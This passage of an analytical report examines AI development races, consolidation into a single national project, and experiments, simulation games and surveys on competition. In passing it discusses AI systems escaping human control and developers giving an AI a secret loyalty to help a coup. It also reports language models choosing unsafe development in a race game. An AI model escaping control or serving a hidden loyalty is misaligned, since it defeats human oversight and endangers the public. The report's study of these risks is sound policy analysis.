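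Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. The hurdle for three developers drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the probability from 25 to 3.8 percent. In this version, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, so the hazard externality matters more.

If the model's figure were below about 11.8 percent, the hazard externality and discounting alone would push developers past the assumed 50 percent research share, so the contest would not be needed to explain it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the model's figure should be higher than these general estimates because it applies only to a rapid takeoff at full speed.

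The claim that more developers race faster also depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same when a developer joins, so each one's share shrinks. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the formula gives hurdles of about 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. A fourth developer would then make each of the others slightly more cautious. The total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because there are more sources of it.

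Delay must also do more good than harm, because it gives safety research more time but lengthens the exposure to dangerous systems at each level of capability. In Gan's main case, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by almost two-thirds. If safety knowledge did not build up at all, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development.

### Restraint, audits and open publication

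When one of the three developers cuts its research to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction achieved if all three follow the rule. Milder restraint does little better in proportion. If one developer limits its research to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three are held to that limit.

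Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments, since they expect competitors to follow. In Gan's model, competitors respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if

prize ÷ enterprise value > N(N − 2)

This always holds with two developers. With three, it holds only if the prize is more than three times enterprise value, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, competitors speed up. Voluntary restraint is therefore more likely to work after consolidation, but having fewer parties also makes a common rule easier to negotiate.

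Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so it leaves the hurdle unchanged at 8.3 percent. If its audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Developers would offset some of the benefit by racing faster, with capability research rising to 75 percent. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on speed, the probability of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

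Such developers would have no computing power left for customers. They accept this because Gan leaves sales revenue out of their payoffs, which probably overstates how much computing power real companies would divert from customers. Gan also does not assess how well the accord's audits would work.

Publishing all capability findings immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule. Each developer's research would advance all of them equally, so nobody could get ahead and each would take the whole hazard into account. Military rivalry makes this hard because publication also helps foreign competitors, an effect Gan leaves out. A government could restrict publication to domestic developers, but it would have to keep the findings from leaking abroad.

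### A merger under military rivalry

Gan's formula can show how military rivalry might undo the benefit of consolidation. The figures in this example come from calculations made for this report, not from Gan's paper.

Suppose a government lets two of three developers merge. With two developers left, π is 0.6 and the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 5.0 percent a month. Suppose the rivalry that prompted the merger also makes being first more decisive, so that κ rises. The hurdle returns to its old level when

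0.5 + 0.6 × κ = 8.25 percent

This gives a κ of about 12.9 percent a month, up from 7.5. A one-year lead would then multiply a developer's odds by about 4.7 instead of 2.5. The merger still slows the race unless κ rises above this level, in which case the two remaining developers race harder than the original three did.

Military rivalry may instead increase the prize, but that alone could not fully cancel the merger's effect. Even an unlimited prize would raise the hurdle for two developers only to about 8.0 percent, because κ still limits the value of a month's lead.

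The threshold depends heavily on how the merger affects hazard. If each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, κ needs to rise only to about 8.3 percent to restore the old hurdle. The merger would still make the world safer in that case because it removes one source of danger, and with both remaining developers at their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would be about 60 percent instead of 75. In Gan's lower-risk case, with the original assumption about hazard, κ would need to roughly double, from about 1 to 2 percent.

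A merger may also speed up development directly. When Gan's model goes from three developers to two, one developer disappears along with its computing power, but a real merger would combine the computing power of both firms. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a developer with twice the computing power and the same 50 percent research share would finish in about 14 months instead of 18, leaving it four fewer months to learn about safety. A merged developer could use its larger resources to go more slowly and carefully, but only if its lead was large enough.

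If a state merges all three of its developers, as some supporters of a single national project propose, and there is no foreign rival, the hurdle drops to 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule. If one equally capable foreign developer remains outside, the hurdle is 5.0 percent, twenty times as high. The merger still helps, because the hurdle was 10.6 percent with four competitors. Rivalry would cancel the benefit of this larger merger if κ rose to about 16.9 percent.

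The remaining foreign developer matters more if its government is hostile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control over AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. A higher κ captures only part of this fear, because a developer in Gan's model does not care who wins if it loses, and it always keeps something of value. A state that sees defeat as a disaster would have a stronger reason to race than the formula implies.

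Models of races between states leave out the number of developers in each state. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a game between the United States and China. Because each country is a single player, a merger between American developers changes nothing in the model. Gan's model includes the number of developers but not states, so predicting the effect of a national merger requires combining two kinds of model that economists have mostly built separately.

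### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms more willing to wait before deploying. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can deploy a new system immediately or test it privately first. Immediate deployment reveals whether the system is safe, while private tests may miss a danger. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half the market if its rival enters later. But the two firms use similar technology, so each has a reason to wait and learn from any accident the other has.

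Suppose tests are perfect and the firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns the industry 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs it 1. Deploying immediately therefore loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55), and the firms would do best to test first. Whether they do so depends on how much of the market the first mover keeps. These market shares, put into Choi and colleagues' formulas, give three results:

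- At 80 percent, going first brings a later gain of 0.135 (0.45 × 0.3). This exceeds the loss, so both firms deploy immediately.
- At 70 percent, the gain is 0.09. A firm waits if it expects its rival to wait but rushes if it expects its rival to rush, because the two would share the early loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".
- At 60 percent, the gain is 0.045, and both firms wait.

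Military rivalry could make two patient firms hasty, just as a larger market share for the first mover can. Haste is also more likely when the firms use similar technology. If one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so each expects a strong competitor later and has more to gain from getting ahead.

The result reverses when tests are less reliable and the technology is riskier. Suppose the chance of an unsafe system is 60 percent, tests catch about 77 percent of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. If one firm deploys immediately, it expects to earn 0.04, while its rival waits to see what happens and expects to earn 0.16. If both wait, each expects to earn 0.08. Neither wants to go first, although one early deployment would give them a higher combined profit (0.20 instead of 0.16).

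The two firms earn less from waiting than they could because each keeps its test results private, so one may release its system even though the other's tests have found the danger they share. By the formula for a monopolist, a merged firm would also test first, earning about 0.26 rather than the 0.20 it would earn by deploying immediately. Consolidation would therefore not make deployment less cautious in this case. Choi and colleagues call the firms' waiting "insufficient entry" only because it lowers the firms' joint profits. They find that when an accident would greatly harm society, welfare is usually highest if nobody deploys early.

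Waiting for a rival to go first helps only if firms survive accidents and learn from them. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for an AI system that escapes human control. In Gan's model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, nobody gets a second chance after a catastrophe. Competitors also have less reason to wait if a military deploys a system in secret, because they may never learn that it failed.

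### A developer without competitors

A single developer does not have to race, but it may still be careless. In Choi and colleagues' model, a monopolist deploys at the best time for society only if its liability for an accident is

total harm ÷ (1 + consumer benefit)

where the firm's profit from a safe system is 1. If an accident would cause harm of 10 and consumers gain 1 from a safe system, the right liability is 5. In the one-period version of the model, the monopolist then deploys only if the chance of an accident is below about 17 percent, which is also best for society. If its liability is only 1, it accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. A government that shields its national champion from lawsuits could therefore lose some of the safety it hoped to gain from consolidation.

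Gan's model cannot show this kind of carelessness, because every developer in it spends a fixed 5 percent on safety. A real monopolist could cut its safety spending, and outsiders would find the cut harder to notice without competitors for comparison. For example, they could not ask why one company tested a model for two weeks when another took two months. Customers unhappy with the monopolist's safety practices also could not switch to another developer.

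*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because this work also improves their products. It also argues that the companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, citing reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. If both claims are right, a monopoly would weaken the pressure to prevent everyday failures but might leave more time for work on catastrophic ones. Whether the monopolist used that time would depend on its owners and any government supervising it.

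Choi and colleagues also note that when banks, hospitals and government agencies all rely on a few AI models, one flaw can disrupt many of them at once. Consolidation increases this risk even if the remaining developer is careful. But having many competing firms offers less protection if they all build on similar technology and share the same flaws.

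## Arguments for and against a single national AI project

Most of the models above leave out who would control a merged developer, and none covers how well it could keep its secrets. Both questions are central to the debate over a single national project, which two American proposals brought to a wide audience in 2024.

### The case for a merger

In *The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028. Leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and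 the state, so the companies would not have to become government agencies. He says he is describing the future rather than recommending it, but he also calls the project the only sane option.

Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends on the American lead over China. Competing American developers might all want to delay a dangerous training run by three months, but each would fear that the others would carry on. A merged project could "spend some of our lead" on the delay without losing to a domestic competitor. He doubts regulation could achieve this, because officials would have to make urgent decisions from ambiguous evidence while AI was rapidly improving itself.

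*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection commissioned by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House research centre, contains some evidence that competition already shortens safety work. Miles Brundage writes that outside testing of new models lasted from a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage accepts that more mature testing explains part of the change. He proposes verified global standards rather than a merger.

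A merger would also pool computing power. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that putting existing resources under one organisation would bring larger training runs forward by about a year, even without much other government help.

An American lead in AI would be worth little if China could steal the finished model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer, though it concedes that a national project "wouldn't be easy" to set up and secure. Aschenbrenner thinks that only the state can provide enough protection, including strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical defence of data centres.

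His last argument is that no chief executive should alone control superintelligence, which he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. Democratic governments already control powerful militaries through courts, laws and norms, such as the duty of officers to refuse illegal orders. Companies could sell civilian versions of the technology later, just as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

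### Where the proposals stand

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this as a sign that many Americans believe a race is under way. Despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the quoted wording does not call for developers to merge. Congress could pay several companies to race, which would speed up development without removing any domestic competitor.

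Neither proposal had produced a merger by May 2026. That month, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared Aschenbrenner's predictions with events and found that Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and the US government had loosened its export controls. Dubach calls this verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later. Government policy has mostly kept developers separate. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission works with many companies.

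*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, disputes that Western AI developers will inevitably merge into one project. Forethought accepts that rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. For example, if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. A government can also protect its military interests through contracts, without merging developers.

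### How a rival might respond

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, but argue that the prospect of that advantage makes a race self-defeating. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded.

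Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do. In that case it is not racing, and the United States has no reason to hurry.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely given the size of its data centres and its demand for electricity.
- The rival thinks it can win. The race is then so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

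A single national project loses its lead if spies can steal its work. Security good enough to stop them gives the rival more reason to attack, and a project concentrated at a few guarded sites is easier to destroy. Loss of control is also more likely if the project's system is to overwhelm every other military and AI system, because its capabilities would have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to adapt their methods of control.

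An attack is far from certain, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and says it is hard to imagine a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But it also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In the RAND and Perry World House essays, James Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force, because defenders can use decoys and keep their systems off computer networks. If he is right, an American project would threaten China less, but losing the race would also be less dangerous for the United States. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still cause an attack.

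These objections apply to any race for military dominance, whether or not the developers merge, since several government-backed companies could also alarm China. A merger adds to the danger because it makes the military purpose official, and so could replace a commercial race with a military one. Forethought points out that a government that creates a project to beat China may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

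Katzke and Futerman would prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, like the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when

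p > 1/9

or about 11 percent. With these numbers, even weak inspections could provide enough trust. But the threshold is low only because a state gains so little by racing alone. If it got 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50 percent sure of the other. If it got more than 10, it would race whatever the other did. Someone who believes that superintelligence brings lasting dominance, and that its builder can control it, would choose a number near the top of this range.

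Inspections may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They concede that military and civilian AI are too similar for arms control in general, but make an exception for superintelligence because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. The case for this exception would be weaker if developers learned to spread training across many sites. In the 2025 essays, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about AGI, arguing that inspectors would need access to a state's military and economic secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones.

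### Power, secrecy and independent checks

Forethought considers a single Western project "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that it is very unsure. Competing developers have staff who understand the technology and a reason to expose each other's malpractice. Without competitors, someone could more easily give an AI system a secret loyalty to one person or group. A single project would also work more closely with the president and have no commercial need to share its best systems. Forethought thinks these conditions would make a coup easier.

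Aschenbrenner also fears a coup, but by the chief executive of a private company. He relies on the constitution to restrain a state project and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. Forethought responds that a government could abandon such safeguards once the project became powerful enough. Independent competitors are harder to remove than these safeguards, which a president who wanted to abuse the project would be unlikely to preserve.

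Secrecy could also hide safety failures. In a classified project, managers who were behind schedule could conceal a failed test from everyone outside a small group, and no competitor could repeat the test. Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about a rival state's progress causes more miscalculation than the progress itself, so fast development that others can observe may be safer than slow development in secret. Her argument depends on governments being able to see signs of progress, such as test results and the scale of training, which a closed project would try to conceal.

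Supporters of a single project emphasise security most among its benefits, but Forethought is unsure how large the security benefit would be. One project has fewer systems to defend than several and can get government help. However, a very large project might have more staff and buildings than the separate companies did, and its importance would attract earlier and more determined attacks. Forethought therefore expects a merger to be better at stopping weaker thieves than at stopping China. It also sees no reason why the government couldn't protect several developers.

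Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its estimate that AI beyond human control has less than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. It acknowledges that a high enough risk of such a catastrophe could outweigh the danger from concentrated power.

### The case for many developers

Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that competition can make AI safer. If two models are equally capable, many customers will choose the safer one, which gives developers a reason to invest in safety. A company might be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than ChatGPT, for example, because it considers Grok riskier. Competitors also try different designs, while a monopolist or a strict regulator may lock in an inferior one.

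Frazier puts OpenAI's share of the consumer market at about 60 percent. That share alone adds 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. He wants governments to help new developers enter the market by opening up public data, providing cheap computing power and supporting shared research on alignment.

His main historical example does not support his argument well. He blames Western Union's dominance for the high price of American telegrams in the 1880s, when ten words cost 38 cents. In England, which he presents as more competitive, twenty words cost 25 cents. But the British government had taken over the domestic telegraph in 1870, so the cheaper service was a state monopoly.

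Customers can also reward only the safety they can observe, which favours work on everyday failures over rare catastrophes. Frazier admits that having more developers may make loss of control and theft more likely. He accepts these risks because he considers stagnation under a monopoly certain, but that choice looks much worse if a single accident could be irreversible.

A government could get some of the benefits of a merger while keeping several developers, for example through a common rule on speed like the one in Gan's model. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve the training of any much more capable model. Alternatively, a national project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind the frontier with companies to adapt and sell. Forethought thinks the design of either system matters more than the number of projects.

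### Whether the race is real

Much of the case for a national project assumes that the winner of the AI race would gain a lasting advantage. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue instead that competition in military AI has no end point, because each side keeps adding capabilities and the other soon catches up. They say a state could make its lead permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival, or by threatening to destroy it.

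Arbel and Tokson conclude that faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress, because AI companies copy each other quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see from the model's success what was possible. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train their models on the answers of a competitor's models. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

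A supporter of a national project could draw the opposite conclusion. Competitors learned from o1 because OpenAI released it, and a secret project would not have to release anything. Arbel and Tokson reply that a real race would bring more espionage, and that models in private data centres are easier to steal than nuclear secrets in government facilities. That could equally be a reason to move the models into government facilities. But Katzke and Futerman note that even those can leak, since Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project.

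Many American politicians believe that falling behind in AI is a military danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says "speed wins", and Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind militarily too. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead has some value, and that the United States and its allies have kept leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment for decades. But they argue that those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

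The disagreement is sharpest over self-improvement. If AI systems could keep accelerating their own development, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous advantages, but consider it reckless to deploy such a system before anyone knows how to control it. Aschenbrenner also worries about control, but concludes that the United States needs a bigger lead to have time to solve the problem.

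*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, though a secret Chinese programme would not show up in public evidence. The paper also notes that the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. But it warns that China may feel forced to race if Americans insist that a race has begun.

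### What the disagreement turns on

The value of a merger depends first on how much it would increase the country's lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and pooling its computing power moves it forward by a year, as Epoch AI estimates. If China does not react, the lead grows to 18 months. The project could then spend a year on safety and still finish six months ahead. If bureaucracy cancels half of the gain, the lead grows only to 12 months. If China steals the model, the United States may have no lead left to use for safety work.

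China's reaction could also cancel the gain. If China pools its own computing power and moves forward by a year too, the American lead stays at six months, but both countries reach dangerous capabilities a year earlier. Forethought considers a Chinese speed-up likely, but says it would view a merger more favourably if China lacked the computing power to respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, greater hostility can also cancel the safety gained from a longer lead.

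Even a secure lead improves safety only if the project's leaders use the extra time for safety work. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would be competent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he assumes Washington would make safety a priority, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A state has a reason to be more careful than a company, since an accident would harm its whole population and not just its customers and shareholders. But it may fear military defeat more than a company fears losing customers. Forethought expects the government's competence to matter with or without a merger, since a government that could run one project safely could probably regulate several developers well.

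## Experiments, simulation games and expert surveys

Formal models predict what competitors will do if they calculate their interests correctly. To study people's actual choices and beliefs, researchers have run experiments in which paid volunteers race each other, simulation games in which officials and specialists respond to imagined crises, and surveys of experts on how dangerous they think competition is. None of these methods measures what developers spend on safety.

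### A laboratory race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race model much like that of Han, Pereira and colleagues into an online game. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, under these rules:

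- A Safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps.
- Players earn a little each round. Two Safe players get 1 each and two Unsafe players get 2 each. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds.
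- The player with the most steps at the end wins a prize of 100, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
- A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The probability is the share of its choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A loser faces no such risk.

A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds, with a maximum of 60 percent, therefore has a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

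Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60, and that people's appetite for risk would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

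The researchers added the 10 percent level after seeing these results, and Unsafe choices rose to 64 percent in the group that played at that level. But this group played months later, and 69 percent of it was South African, compared with 23 percent of the group at the 60 percent level. In regressions that adjusted for nationality and other traits, the differences between risk levels were not statistically significant.

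The rules help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players choose Safe in all nine rounds, each earns 9 plus half the prize, or 59. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize unless there is a setback. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, the chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so the player can expect about 99. Choosing Unsafe in every round would bring only about 12. A high maximum therefore gives players a strong reason not to choose Unsafe every round, but they still have a strong reason to choose it once or twice to get ahead.

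### Copying a rival and falling behind

The experiment's title refers to a pattern that Fernández Domingos and Han found in exploratory analyses they had not registered in advance. Such findings warrant more caution, because researchers who look for many patterns in the same data will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. If developers imitate each other similarly, one developer's shortcuts or restraint could spread to others.

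The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 25 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. When both players had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, neither the rival's last choice nor race position quite reached the usual threshold for significance.

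A player's position also depends partly on earlier choices, since players who take more risks move ahead faster. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates describe only associations, so their data do not show that falling behind causes unsafe development.

The experiment also cannot show how much competition reduces safety, because every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat it, and only the risk varied. Having some participants develop the technology alone would provide the missing comparison. The setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the game contains no hazard externality. Participants played companies competing for a £2 prize, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about states that fear military defeat.

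### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-company game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices differed greatly:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
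| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

These figures don't indicate how cautious OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are as companies. Players with similar figures could also decide differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices were less tied to what its rival had just done. When Pham and colleagues tried to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more from one another than repeated runs of most models did.

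Depending on the model, the share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk instead of very cautious. People's actual appetite for risk had almost no effect on their choices.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but a plausible choice does not prove that a model has kept track of the state of the race.

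Neither people nor language models behaved as theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy whichever strategy earns the most. Pham and colleagues report that, with its main settings, the model predicts 99 percent Unsafe choices when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. People's choices hardly changed between 60 and 90 percent. The model comes closer to the human results only with settings that make players' behaviour much more random. Such models may therefore exaggerate how sharply real competitors respond to risk.

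Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two OpenAI models. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the effect of consolidation. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time.

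That doesn't refute Gan or the other economists who expect more competitors to make a race more dangerous. The companies in the game share a fixed benefit each round, so adding a company also changes what everyone earns. If all choose Safe, each company earns 0.33 per round with three companies, earns nothing with four, and loses 0.2 with five. The prompts also get longer as companies are added. Pham and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of the number of companies. The human experiment had only two-player races.

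Han co-authored the original race model, the human experiment and the language-model study, so these are not independent tests of the same idea.

### Role-playing exercises

Players in a laboratory race experiment can choose between only two options, while players in a role-playing exercise can propose a treaty, a subsidy or a government takeover. However, the designers of the role-playing exercise decide which crisis the players face.

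Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a structured tabletop game in 2019. Players act as governments, including China's, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. Its facilitators oversaw 43 games between 2020 and 2024, and an independent party then questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had learned.

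The people who ran the game recalled that races made the simulated world less stable, that avoiding catastrophe depended on international cooperation, and that corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile. This last point matters for consolidation because many formal models treat a country and its developers as a single player, but a state that backs a national champion may find that the company has different goals. These lessons rest on the organizers' memories, and the game's rules set governments and developers competing from the start, so it can't show how likely such a race is.

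The RAND Corporation runs shorter exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, which implies about 13 players on average. The players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. A later page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, reports hundreds of simulations.

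*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario most relevant to military rivalry. In six sessions, players advised the US president on a two-stage crisis. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American developer then claimed that it had passed a threshold for AGI and asked for direct government support.

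Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give developers access to sensitive or even classified data. All of these would speed up development, but their effect on consolidation depends on which companies benefit. Reserving investment and classified data for the company that asked for help would create a national champion, while offering them to every developer might keep more companies competing. Looser energy rules would help any company that builds data centres, though the largest have the most to gain.

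Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage also favoured more aggressive action, which would require the government to bypass its normal procedures.

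The same intelligence reports led to opposite recommendations, depending on what players already believed about AGI. This fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a state's choice between racing and pausing depends on whether it fears catastrophe more than defeat. The result also suggests that military rivalry does not automatically make officials favour speed.

Every group in RAND's exercise faced a Chinese programme with a 12-month deadline, so the exercise cannot show how much the rivalry changed their advice. RAND could test this by giving some groups the same request from the American developer without the news from China. If those groups offered the company less money or asked for more safety checks, that would be evidence that rivalry affects the advice. Even then, the players would be spending imaginary money and would not have to answer to voters or shareholders.

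Other RAND scenarios present different threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions in which players acted as a committee of the National Security Council. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals that include monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, better early warning of biological threats, and more counterintelligence. These are mostly tasks for the state, so taking them on would raise government spending on safety and security but might not raise spending by AI developers.

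### Forecasts and expert surveys

At one forecasting workshop, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered a future in which the United States is the first country to develop AI of a specified advanced level, and does so by 2035. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build it. They counted a project as government-led if the government decides whether training starts and stops, and acquires the finished model.

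Their average estimate was 34 percent. The policy experts gave a higher estimate (40 percent) than the forecasters (28 percent), and the average range of uncertainty ran from 11 to 61 percent. These figures are not estimates of the probability of a merger, because a government could meet the definition by taking control of one developer while its competitors remained independent.

The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers a much wider range of AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants assessed 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025.

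Experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5 on average, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 percent probability that competition would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Because this definition includes purely financial disasters, the estimate is not a forecast of losing control of AI.

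Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise. Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and competition was not in the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 percent. Specialists on competition may understand its dangers better than other experts, or they may have chosen their field because they were already worried about it.

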